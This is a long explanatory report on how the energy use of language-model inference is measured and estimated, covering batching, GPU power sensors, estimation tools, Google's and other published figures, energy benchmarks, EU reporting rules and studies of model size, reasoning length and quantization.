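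Some published figures divide a facility's whole power budget by the number of tokens it produces, instead of measuring power. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns against mixing these figures with readings from chip sensors. A budget has to cover more than the equipment draws on average. For example, the two chips in the Blackwell study could have drawn 1,200 W together but averaged no more than about 840 W, so a calculation from their maximum power would have overstated their electricity use by at least 40%.

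### How busy the server is

The number of requests that a server handles at once can change the result far more than the boundary does. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, and a single reading can serve all the conversations in the batch. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 4-bit numbers, which takes up 35 gigabytes. Reading it once uses about 1.1 joules with a type of data-centre memory from 2017. That is 1.1 joules per token for a single user, but about 0.03 for each of 32 simultaneous users. The saving eventually levels off, partly because the chip also has to read separate data about the earlier tokens in each conversation.

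*Dissecting Transformers* (Jain, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small model Llama-3.2-3B used 40% to 45% less energy per request when it processed two requests at a time instead of one, and up to 80% less with larger batches.

Luo and colleagues found much larger differences between kinds of work on the Blackwell server. In the table, the agent's speed and the server's power for the mathematics problems are calculated from the team's other figures.

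| Work | Server power (W) | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coding agent | 1,406 | 24 | 58.4 |
| One mathematics problem at a time | 1,430 | 48 | 29.8 |
| Conversations, 1 request per second | 1,185 | 401 | 2.96 |
| Conversations, 4 requests per second | 1,327 | 1,158 | 1.15 |
| Conversations, 16 requests per second | 1,375 | 1,494 | 0.92 |

The server's power varied by only about a fifth, but the number of tokens it wrote per second varied 62-fold, so energy per token depended almost entirely on how fast it wrote them. The processors, for example, drew about 340 W at every request rate, so they used less energy per token as traffic rose.

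The coding agent used 63 times as much electricity per token as the busiest server. Solving one mathematics problem at a time already took 32 times as much, so most of the gap has little to do with agents. The agent used about twice that because it processed a growing conversation at every step and left the chips nearly idle while it ran commands and tests. A company running many agents on the same server could avoid much of the gap by batching their requests.

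The mathematics problem in the earlier example would take 2.7 Wh instead of 87 Wh at the busiest server's rate of 0.92 joules per token. A long answer probably couldn't reach that rate, because it needs more stored data than a short conversation. Of the two most common shortcuts in testing, counting only the chips leaves out about half of the data centre's electricity, while testing one request at a time adds far more than that. On these figures, a tester who took both shortcuts would report 51 Wh for an answer that might take 3 to 4 Wh in a busy data centre, including spare machines and cooling.

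Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested one question at a time to separate the efficiency of the model and chip from the effects of scheduling, but their router simulation ran the large cloud model in batches of 16. Batching lowers the large model's electricity use and so leaves less to save, which makes the simulated saving of 80.4% even harder to explain.

Load varies even within one company. In the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, the AI chips used 0.10 Wh for the typical prompt. Elsworth and colleagues use this figure to approximate a benchmark on fully occupied chips. Including Google's less busy data centres raises it to 0.14 Wh, and adding the rest of the equipment raises it to 0.24 Wh.

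Operators can also limit how much power a chip may draw. Luo and colleagues found that a limit of 400 W per chip didn't slow the mathematics problems. A limit of 300 W made them 3.1 times slower and raised the energy per token to 2.5 times its level at 400 W, because the rest of the server kept drawing power for longer. For conversations at four requests per second, the 300 W limit gave the lowest energy per token in the comparison, 4% below the 400 W limit. But the team's earlier run at the same rate, in the table above, used slightly less energy per token than either, so the 4% difference may be just variation between runs.

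### How chips report their power

Most Nvidia chips measure their own power by passing the incoming current through a small resistor, and nvidia-smi, a program that comes with the chip's software, displays the result. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) compared the readings from more than 70 of these chips with those of an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gave the accuracy as within 5 W, but they found errors of up to 5%, which is over 30 W on a chip that draws 700 W.

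Researchers found that nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool, measures power for only a quarter of the running time on two data-centre chips, the A100 and H100. The power during the other three quarters can be very different. When they ran the same third-of-a-second program repeatedly on an A100, nvidia-smi gave values from 80 W to 200 W. Their recommended procedures reduced the error in energy measurements by 35% on average.

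This problem matters less for long tests, because a quarter of the time should be a fair sample if the chip works steadily for several minutes. The risk is greater with a single short answer, or with any work whose power use rises and falls in step with the sensor's sampling.

Checking the sensor more often helps only up to the rate at which it updates. Nvidia's chips produce about ten new readings a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected a value every 50 milliseconds, or 20 a second, so on such chips about half of their values would repeat the one before. They acknowledge that measuring power through software can introduce errors of 10% to 15%.

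Researchers who study very short calculations deal with slow sensors by repeating the work. Jain and colleagues measured individual components of a model, some of which finish in 10 to 100 millionths of a second. When they repeated a component only ten times, some readings were zero, so they ran small components 10,000 times without a pause and divided the total energy by 10,000.

Manufacturers' sensors also cover different equipment. Nvidia's documentation describes its reading as the power of the entire board, including the chip and its memory. On Apple's computers, Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted only the graphics part of the main chip, which leaves out the chip's ordinary processors and probably its memory. Their Nvidia figures leave out the server that a data-centre chip needs. Counting both machines in full could therefore change their comparison between Apple's M4 Max and Nvidia's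 chips in either direction.

### Programs that estimate the rest

Many researchers want to know how much electricity the whole computer uses without buying a meter. Henderson and colleagues released an early program for this, experiment-impact-tracker, in 2020, but the free program CodeCarbon soon became more widely used. CodeCarbon records power while a model runs. Its developers prefer to read energy counters where the hardware has them, because a counter adds up energy continuously, which they describe as more accurate than taking separate power readings.

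CodeCarbon reads an AI chip's power from the chip itself. For ordinary processors, it uses built-in counters if it can reach them, but on many Linux computers only an administrator can. It then usually falls back on an estimate. CodeCarbon's *Methodology* gives the formula for a whole machine:

power = rated power × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

The formula estimates power from load, the share of the processors' capacity in use. The documentation describes the shape of its curve as a plausible default not based on measurements. The two processors in the Blackwell server had a combined rating of 660 W and drew about 340 W while serving conversations. The formula would give 340 W only at a load of about 77%. At a load of 20%, it would give 71 W, which is about 270 W too low.

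CodeCarbon also estimates memory power, by guessing how many memory modules the computer has and allowing about 5 W for each of the first few. It assigns the same 38 W to a server with 128 gigabytes of memory as to one with a terabyte. Memory uses little power compared with AI chips, so this error usually matters less. CodeCarbon leaves out fans and other peripherals, and assumes the data centre has no overhead unless the user enters a figure.

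Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked CodeCarbon on a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090. He put a basic household energy meter between the computer and the wall socket and filmed its display. He then ran 30 image-recognition models and 20 language models. CodeCarbon's totals were consistently 20% to 30% too low.

An error that is nearly the same for every model has little effect on comparisons between models. If CodeCarbon records 70% of one model's electricity use and 80% of another's, the ratio between them is off by about 14%. But the figures themselves are 20% to 30% too low, which matters when comparing them with wall-meter readings or using them to estimate emissions.

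Fischer also tested a simpler method from the ML Emissions Calculator, an online tool that multiplies the running time by a fixed power for each type of chip, which was 300 W for this computer. The largest model actually drew 534 W, and the smallest ones drew less than 300 W. The method therefore overstated the electricity used by small models by up to 40% and understated that of large ones by up to 40%. This error makes large models look better than they are. A large model that uses four times as much electricity as a small one could appear to use only 1.7 times as much.

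When Fischer ran the image models on the ordinary processor alone, without the AI chip, both methods' errors were more than ten times as large for nearly every model. He tested a single computer, so the exact percentages may not apply to others.

### Parameters and calculations as substitutes

Schwartz and colleagues preferred counting floating-point operations to measuring electricity. But even on a single chip, electricity use doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations.

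Jain and colleagues measured the energy that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used to process a prompt. A prompt of 8 tokens took 18.4 joules, while one of 128 tokens took 28.8 joules. The longer prompt needs roughly 16 times as many operations but took only 1.6 times as much energy. They describe the pattern with the equation

energy = E₀ + k × operations

where E₀ is a fixed amount for running the model at all and k is the extra energy for each operation. For gpt-oss-20b, their measurements imply a fixed amount of about 18 joules. Someone who estimated energy from operations alone would miss it, and would conclude that short prompts use almost nothing.

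The value of k is also higher for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, than for the simpler multiplications that make up most of the computation. Jain and colleagues think this is because attention has several stages and accesses memory irregularly. Two models with the same number of operations can therefore use different amounts of energy if one relies more on attention.

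The software used to run a model also affects how much electricity it uses. Jain and colleagues ran the attention step of Qwen2.5-3B with several programs that do the same job. The basic version used 70 millijoules, and one that merged many small operations into larger ones used 34. For Gemma 3 4B, the same change cut energy use from 100 to 42 millijoules.

Parameter counts are no more dependable. In Fischer's tests, electricity use generally rose with model size, but TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Phi-3, with 3.8 billion, used far less than their size would suggest. Estimates for closed models are weaker still because companies often don't publish the parameter count. EcoLogits, a tool that uses rumoured counts, gives between 1.83 and 6.95 Wh for a short answer of 50 tokens. Epoch AI, using different assumptions, estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt. Estimating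 electricity use from token counts works better on a fixed set-up, but the estimates can be far off when the load changes, as the 63-fold range on the Blackwell server shows.

### Google's figure for a typical prompt

Outsiders can't meter the servers that run closed models, so they depend on what the companies publish. Elsworth and colleagues measured the electricity reaching the power supplies of the machines behind the Gemini app. They included the smaller models that sort and route prompts, and divided the total by the number of prompts to get 0.24 Wh per prompt, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds.

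The figure leaves out training, data storage, the network outside Google's data centres and users' own devices. It also covers only text prompts, not image or video generation.

Google's way of finding the median also leaves out much of the variation in energy use between prompts. The team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model that serves the app. They then ranked the models from lowest to highest average, counted through the prompts in that order to the halfway point, and reported the average for the model that served that prompt. If 60% of prompts went to a model that averages 0.24 Wh and 40% to one that averages 3 Wh, this method would give 0.24 Wh, although the average prompt would use 1.34 Wh.

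Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use a great deal of energy and would distort the average. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe a typical prompt, but estimating Gemini's total electricity use requires the average, which they don't report. They also don't report the accuracy or length of the answers, so readers can't calculate accuracy per joule from the figure.

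According to the same paper, the energy for the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. That implies about 7.9 Wh per median prompt in May 2024, more than twice the roughly 3 Wh de Vries estimated for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023. Elsworth and colleagues credit a 23-fold fall to model improvements and a 1.4-fold fall to better use of the machines. The model improvements they list include smaller models distilled from larger ones, such as Gemini Flash, so part of the 23-fold fall may come from moving the typical prompt to a smaller model. The 23-fold fall therefore isn't evidence that a model of a given size became 23 times as efficient.

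Google's disclosure is still far more useful than most. OpenAI put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh without saying which equipment that figure covers or how it was measured. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have become less open about environmental impact as their models have grown, and that misleading figures have taken the place of the missing data.

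### Estimating closed models from open ones

By September 2026, no AI company had published figures comparing the energy use of its own models, according to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). That month the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating models' energy use.

The team ran more than 20 open models, with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, on known hardware. They varied the chips, the batching and how they split each model between chips, and measured the electricity over more than 2,400 test runs. They then matched each closed model to the open models whose observed performance was closest, and used those models' power measurements to estimate a range for it. The estimates include the server, idle machines and data-centre overhead, so their boundary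 is close to Google's.

Google's models need a different method because they run on Google's own chips, called TPUs, which outsiders have no tool for measuring directly. For Gemini, the team started from the electricity use that Google reported for its chips and adjusted that figure using each model's observed performance and published data on the chips' power.

On the dashboard, every model receives the same number of tokens. The comparison therefore shows how much electricity a model uses to process a fixed amount of text, and leaves out the fact that some models write much more than others. The group reports these findings:

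- For the same task, the choice of model can change the energy used more than 30-fold.
- In about one in five comparisons between two models, the one with the lower price used more energy.
- On average, the companies' top tiers (Opus, Sol and Gemini Pro) needed almost four times the energy of their light ones (Haiku, Terra and Gemini Flash).
- A typical session with an agent used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model.
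- A model's release date had no meaningful relationship with its energy use.

Given the price result, choosing the cheaper model is a fairly good way to save electricity when nothing else is known, since a guess would be wrong in half of the comparisons. The figure for agents is for whole sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 63-fold gap per token on the Blackwell server.

The finding about release dates and Google's 33-fold improvement in one year can both be true, because they come from different kinds of comparison. Google followed a service over time, including changes in its software and in which model served the typical prompt. CLEER compares models with each other, and a newer model may be larger and more capable than the one before. If it does better work for the same energy per token, its accuracy per joule is higher.

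CLEER's main weakness is the matching. If a large model answers quickly because the company running it puts fewer users on each chip, an outsider could mistake it for a small one and underestimate its electricity use. The estimates also can't serve as an independent check on the companies, because the team calibrated them against the few figures that companies have published. The group presents CLEER as a stopgap until better data appears. The group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap that he hopes any provider who thinks the estimates are wrong will "prove it with some actual data".

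### What the benchmarks hold fixed

Open models are easier to compare, because anyone can run them under standard conditions. Three projects do this, and each holds something different constant.

| Benchmark | Held fixed | Allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Type of chip (Nvidia H100), prompts, number format, one request at a time | Model |
| ML.ENERGY | Realistic, steady traffic and the software that measures chip energy | Model, chip and batch size |
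| MLPerf Power | Task and minimum accuracy | Chips, servers and software |

Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* comes closest to a like-for-like comparison of models. It tests ten tasks, such as writing text and recognising images, with 1,000 examples each. But it runs requests one at a time, which a data centre would rarely do, so its results overstate the electricity that a busy service uses. ML.ENERGY tests models under a more realistic load but measures only the electricity used by the chips. MLPerf Power is mainly for people choosing hardware. Companies submit power figures voluntarily, and the benchmark still emphasises speed.

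Corrections for equipment that wasn't measured also differ. AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for processors and memory and a further 20% for the data centre, which multiplies the chips' electricity by 1.56. *MIT Technology Review* doubled ML.ENERGY's figures. Google's own data gives a factor of about 1.7. These corrections vary much less than the effects of load, so a reader comparing two benchmarks should first check how many requests each server was handling.

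AI Energy Score also rates models from one to five stars, with five for those that use the least electricity. It rates text models in three size classes: up to 20 billion parameters, 20 to 66 billion, and more than 66 billion. A five-star model in the largest class can therefore use more electricity than a one-star model in the smallest. The stars help someone who has already chosen a model size, but they can't show whether a larger model is worth its extra electricity. They also don't reflect accuracy, which Hugging Face advises users to check separately. Like the ratings from Mehditabar and colleagues, the stars are relative to the other models in the set, and the project recalculates them about every six months.

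AI Energy Score also accepts closed models. A company can run the test itself and upload the logs with a signed statement that they are accurate. ML.ENERGY's software works only on models that researchers can run themselves.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation. The requirement took effect for new models in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce it from August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the law classes the model as a systemic risk.

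Companies have to hand over the documentation only when the EU's AI Office or a national regulator asks for it, so the public doesn't see the figures. Companies that don't know a model's energy consumption may work it out from the computing resources they used. The Act doesn't require them to report electricity per answer or set a measurement boundary. The Commission may prescribe a common method of measurement, but without one, two companies could both comply with figures as far apart as the 51 and 139 Wh for the same mathematics problem.

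## What measurements show when models grow or reason for longer

Comparisons of accuracy and electricity are most reliable when one team runs many models on the same equipment. Several teams have done this since 2025, testing the effects of using a larger model and of letting a model reason for longer. Both usually take more electricity, but the change in accuracy ranges from a gain of more than 30 points to a small loss.

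### Size alone

Pronk and Zhao (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, measured the energy use of Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size. They ran seven versions, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a computer with two Nvidia RTX 3090 chips and had them finish everyday sentences. Energy per request fell as more requests arrived together and levelled off at about 100, so they compared the models there. At that load, energy per request rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

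The 410-million-parameter version was an exception, because it used about as much energy as the one-billion-parameter version. It has 24 layers, compared with 16 in the larger version, and extra layers slow a chip down, as they did in Dehghani and colleagues' image models.

Pronk and Zhao didn't record accuracy, but electricity use that rises this fast usually means lower accuracy per joule for the larger model.

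Model size has a weaker effect on energy use when a chip serves one request at a time. Yang and Armour tested this on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A model with 12 billion active parameters used 9.8 joules per token, and one with 70 billion used 33, so almost six times the parameters took 3.4 times the energy.

Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between total size and electricity use. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models that produce text, images or video. An Alibaba Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the 32-billion version, which uses all its parameters. But a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy per token than the 32-billion version because it had to be spread over more chips.

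Total size also matters because parameters take up memory that a server could otherwise use for batching. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100, but Chung and colleagues could serve only 64 requests at once that way. With two chips they could serve 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. Yang and Armour tested two models that were too large for their chip by keeping some of the parameters in slower memory. They used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as expected from the trend among models that fitted.

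### What larger models gain

*La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 open models on 66 datasets in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Scores on multiple-choice tests exclude the points that guessing would earn. Larger models used more energy, and models that used more energy tended to score higher.

Qwen2.5-32B, stored as 4-bit numbers, averaged 55.7 points over the four languages and used more than 30 kWh. Salamandra-2B, a small model from Barcelona, averaged 40.5 points and used less than 2.1 kWh. The larger model scored about 15 points higher but used at least 14 times as much electricity.

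Models of the same size can also differ in energy use. Google's Gemma-2-9B comes in a base version, which averaged 54.8 points, and a version tuned to follow instructions, which averaged 54.9. The tuned version used a third of the energy, a difference Grandury and colleagues attribute to the wordiness of base models. The team ran one request at a time, so their kilowatt-hour figures are much higher than a busy server's would be.

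Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI: Cost of LLM-Based Code Completion*, studied a more specialised task by running 25 open models with up to 20 billion parameters on one Nvidia A100 chip. In one of their two benchmarks, a model fills a gap in a program, and the answer counts only if the completed program passes its tests. The table shows some of the models, all with their parameters stored as 16-bit numbers.

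| Model | Python solved | Python energy (Wh) | Java solved | Java energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Code 3B | 51.8% | 36 | 36.3% | 27 |
| Granite Code 8B | 65.2% | 64 | 69.6% | 55 |
| Granite Code 20B | 64.2% | 167 | 65.9% | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 57.0% | 17 | 65.1% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 88.2% | 31 | 29.9% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 5.8% | 49 | 7.6% | 46 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 73.6% | 31 | 89.3% | 33 |

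The 20-billion-parameter Granite model used about 2.5 times as much energy as the 8-billion-parameter one and solved slightly fewer problems. In Python, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 31 points higher than the 1.5B version while using less than twice the energy, but in Java it solved fewer than half as many problems. The Java drop is so large that something other than ability, such as the format of the model's answers, may explain part of it. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which activates only about 4 billion of its 16 billion parameters, did best in Java.

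A small model can also use more electricity than a large one. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B used 0.74 joules per token, about a quarter of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's 3.1 joules. But it wrote about 6.5 times as many tokens on the Python problems, so it used more electricity in total, and it solved almost none of the problems. Alizadeh and colleagues draw their accuracy-energy frontier using energy per token, which leaves out the electricity wasted on the extra tokens.

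In their other test, models predict the next line of a program, given code from the rest of the project. Supplying more code used more electricity but rarely improved the answers. With 2,000 tokens of Python code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B used 33 Wh, and its lines were 47.9% similar to the real ones. With 32,000 tokens, it used 85 Wh, and the similarity was 42.2%. The problems differed between the two lengths, so harder problems may explain some of the drop.

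In this test, writing one token took about as much energy as reading 121. But agents read so much that their input still matters. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that a typical agent request, with a prompt of 68,000 tokens, takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary request. Storing the processed prompt for reuse brings this down only to 4.8 times, because the model still has to use the stored prompt for every token it writes.

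### Most open models use more electricity than they need

Yang and Armour's study is the broadest comparison of accuracy and measured electricity so far. It covered 86 open models from eleven families, with between 0.8 and 400 billion parameters, and half were mixture-of-experts models. Many could run with thinking mode on or off, or at several levels of effort. Counting each setting separately gave 134 configurations.

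Yang and Armour tested each configuration on seven benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, science, two levels of mathematics, coding and software tool use. To keep the servers busy, they sent 1.5 times as many requests as the servers would accept at once. They excluded measurements from the start and end of each run, when the chips were less busy.

The team grouped models by the memory they need, then ran the smallest on an Nvidia RTX 5090, the middle group on an RTX PRO 6000, and the largest on eight H100 chips. A configuration's score is its average over the seven benchmarks. Its energy figure is the geometric mean of the seven totals (the seventh root of their product), which keeps the coding test, the one that uses the most electricity, from dominating the result.

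Of the 82 configurations in the main comparison, 21 were on the accuracy-energy frontier. Depending on the group, the others used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much electricity as another configuration that scored at least as well. In the worst case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b scored 77.6 with thinking and used 1,307 Wh, while Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 79.5 without thinking and used 49 Wh.

A model could land on the frontier by chance. In the medical test by Sudhi and colleagues, a 1% difference in electricity was enough to put one there. Yang and Armour checked for this by redrawing the test questions and varying the energy figures 2,000 times. Eighteen of their 21 frontier models stayed on the frontier in at least 85% of the draws, and the other three had close rivals.

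Energy per correct answer varies just as widely among accurate models. For the 29 configurations that got at least 80% of the AIME mathematics problems right, it ranged from 1.5 Wh for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort to 50 Wh for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 with thinking. Part of that 33-fold gap comes from hardware, since gpt-oss-120b ran on one chip and GLM-4.7 on eight. Across the benchmarks, energy per correct answer correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.12 to 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the configurations.

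A buyer could often save more electricity by choosing a more efficient model with the same accuracy than by accepting a less accurate one.

### Tokens matter more than parameters

Among Yang and Armour's models, energy use correlated more strongly with the number of tokens a model generated (0.70 to 0.79) than with its number of active parameters (0.28 to 0.52). This is consistent with the Pythia family, where energy use rose almost in proportion to size. The Pythia versions differ in little except size, while Yang and Armour's models came from many developers and differed greatly in how much text they generated.

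Ranking configurations by token count still puts 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order of energy use, compared with 50% for random guessing. For example, with thinking turned off, Gemma-3-12B and the smaller Gemma-4-E2B generated almost the same number of tokens, but Gemma-3-12B used 23 times as much energy.

The error also changes which models look efficient. Yang and Armour drew a second frontier using tokens in place of energy, and it included only 10 of the 25 models on the energy frontier. It left out Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which writes many tokens but uses little energy for each, and included a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which writes few tokens but uses about 3 joules for each. Judging efficiency by token counts alone would favour large models that give short answers.

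### What thinking mode gains

Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of configurations, each pair running the same model on the same hardware with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the seven benchmarks took 3.7 times as much energy on average. Scores rose by a median of 4.5 points and a mean of 6.3, but fell in eight of the pairs.

Accuracy per joule almost always falls when models grow or reason for longer. If a model's score rises from 75 to 79.5 points but it uses 3.7 times the energy, its accuracy per joule drops by about 70%.

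The gain from thinking depended heavily on the model family. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points and the GLM models 12. The Qwen models lost a median of 0.7 points, and all eight pairs that scored lower with thinking were Qwen models. Models that did well without thinking tended to gain less from it.

Thinking configurations had the highest score in all three hardware groups, but in each group a configuration without thinking came within five points of that score using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. Only 6 of the 42 thinking configurations were on the frontier, compared with 15 of the 40 others. Whether up to five more points are worth four to six times the electricity depends on how serious a mistake would be.

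A short chain of reasoning may give most of the benefit of a longer one. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) compared reasoning limits of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens, using the same model, prompt and space for the final answer. Extra reasoning brought diminishing returns in correct answers per joule, most clearly where accuracy was already high with a short limit.

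### How the output limit changes the results

Some of the losses from thinking occurred because Yang and Armour marked an answer as wrong if the output limit cut it off before the final result. With thinking on, the share of cut-off answers rose from 3% to 17%. For the four Qwen configurations that lost the most points, the share was between 25% and 62%.

The team estimated how much a higher limit could help by assuming that the cut-off answers would have been right as often as the finished ones. The four Qwen configurations would then have scored between 78 and 88. The estimate is optimistic, because a model probably runs longest on the problems it finds hardest, and it leaves out the electricity needed to finish the answers. Even so, every configuration without thinking that was on the frontier stayed there.

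Yang and Armour then reran four thinking configurations with token limits from 8,000 to 128,000. Raising the limit above the main test's 32,000 increased scores on the 2026 AIME problems by 7 to 25 points and on the coding test by 6 to 21, and used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. It also changed the ranking on the AIME problems, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash was last of the four at 32,000 tokens and first at the highest limit. A ranking by accuracy per joule therefore applies only to the token limit used in the test.

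The gap in electricity use between early and late tokens is wider on a busy server. As answers grow, the stored data for each one fills more of the chips' memory, so the server can work on fewer at once. In these runs, the number of answers in progress fell to between 19% and 37% of its starting level, while the chips still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power. Energy per token was therefore 2.0 to 4.9 times as high for the last 8,000 tokens as for the first 8,000.

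This helps explain why, at the final doubling of the limit, GLM-5.3-Flash needed 239 times as much energy as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning for each additional AIME point. The energy for each extra point depends on the energy per token, the number of extra tokens and the number of points they bring. GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters and runs on eight H100 chips, while Nemotron has 3 billion and fits on a single RTX 5090. Size probably accounts for only a small part of the gap. The rest would have to come from longer answers and smaller gains. For example, a model that used six times as much energy per token, wrote four times as many extra tokens and gained a tenth as many points would use 240 times as much energy per point.

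On the coding test, one model used 5 Wh per additional point and the other used 1,869 Wh. A company could reasonably set a high limit for the first and a low one for the second.

### Longer reasoning or a larger model

Yang and Armour's results suggest that reasoning at length uses a lot of energy, but an earlier study recommended it as a way to save energy. In *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025) compared ordinary versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that developers had trained to reason at length on the output of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. They also had the ordinary models answer each question five times and took a majority vote.

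On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smallest reasoning model got 83.2% right using 135 Wh, while the largest ordinary model got 45.7% right using 425 Wh. The small reasoning model's accuracy per Wh was almost six times as high.

The results for coding were less clear. Going from the 1.5-billion-parameter ordinary model to the 7-billion one raised accuracy by 16.8 points and cut energy per question by 40%. Adding reasoning to the smallest model raised accuracy by a similar amount, 17.3 points, but used 57% more energy. Reasoning had the advantage only at higher accuracy, where the 7-billion reasoning model gained 28.1 points per extra watt-hour, compared with 20.7 for the 32-billion ordinary model.

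The table shows how much energy each method used compared with an ordinary model answering once.

| Tasks | Reasoning model | Five answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.7 times | 2.6 times |
| Coding | 10.4 times | 2.0 times |
| Common sense | 1.1 times | 4.7 times |

On one coding benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used 97 times as much energy as the ordinary version, mainly because it wrote far more tokens. That ratio is far above the average for coding.

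Voting added little accuracy for the electricity it used. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right, the majority of five independent answers will be right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, so voting makes a weak model worse. This calculation somewhat understates the benefit of voting, because wrong answers often differ from one another and the right one can win with only two votes.

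On the common-sense tests, the smallest ordinary model beat reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues conclude that reasoning can't supply missing facts. But the models answered these multiple-choice questions with a single token, so they had no chance to reason first. The result may show only that training a model to reason doesn't improve its immediate answers.

### Why the two studies agree

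Reasoning multiplied energy use by almost the same factor in both studies, 3.66 on mathematics in Jin and colleagues' and 3.7 across all seven benchmarks in Yang and Armour's. But it raised the accuracy of Jin and colleagues' smallest model on mathematics by 34.3 points, while the median gain in Yang and Armour's study was 4.5 points.

The ordinary models of 2025 had much more room for improvement. They wrote about 200 tokens per answer, and none scored above 48.3% on MATH-500, whatever the limit on answer length. Many newer models work through a problem step by step even with thinking off, so thinking mode adds less to them. Luo and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B wrote 5,991 tokens per AIME problem without thinking and 10,506 with it.

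The studies also compared reasoning with different alternatives. Jin and colleagues compared it with using an ordinary model up to 21 times as large. Yang and Armour compared each model with itself and with every other model in its group, including mixture-of-experts models that use little energy per token. A small model that reasons can beat a large one that answers badly but still lose to a newer model that answers well without reasoning.

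Both studies suggest using extra reasoning selectively, because a model may fail on hard problems without it but wastes electricity using it on easy ones. Jin and colleagues found that models wrote more on harder questions, and that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. Most correct answers took fewer than 12,000 tokens, so they proposed stopping the models at about 13,000, which they estimated would save 14%. That cutoff could lose correct answers, since Yang and Armour found with higher limits that some models reached many of their correct AIME answers only after 32,000 tokens.

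### Chat and problem solving

Chung and colleagues compared the energy that models used to answer graduate-level science questions with reasoning on and to hold ordinary conversations with reasoning off. The science questions took 25 times as much energy per response (4,625 joules against 184) because the responses had about ten times as many tokens and each token took about 2.5 times as much energy.

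One model, Qwen3 32B, did both kinds of work on a single B200 chip.

| | Conversation | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Tokens per response | 627 | 7,035 |
| Joules per token, 128 requests at once | 0.209 | 0.312 |
| Joules per token, largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per response | 95 | 2,192 |

Long answers took up so much memory that the chip could handle only a quarter as many at once, which raised the energy per token to about twice that of conversation. Even at equal batch sizes, a token in a long answer took 1.5 times as much energy.

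This is why estimates of the cost of reasoning vary so much.

| Study | What it compared | Energy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | One model on AIME problems, one at a time | 1.8 times |
| Yang and Armour | The same models on seven benchmarks, busy servers | 3.7 times |
| Jin and colleagues | Models of the same size on mathematics, 16 questions at a time | 3.7 times |
| Chung and colleagues | Science questions with reasoning and chat without it | 25 times |

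In Luo and colleagues' test, energy per token hardly changed with thinking on, because the server handled one request at a time and so had no batch to shrink. The figure from Chung and colleagues combines harder questions with more reasoning, so it doesn't show the effect of switching on thinking for the same question. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because conversations have no correct answers to score against. It is useful for predicting how much a data centre's electricity use will grow if its users move from chatting to solving problems.

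### Storing parameters with fewer digits

Unlike using a smaller model or less reasoning, lowering numerical precision can save electricity without reducing accuracy. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs in which the developer had released the same model in 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The 8-bit version used less energy in 27 of the 28 pairs, and 27% less on average. The median score changed by 0.15 points, which is within the range of chance.

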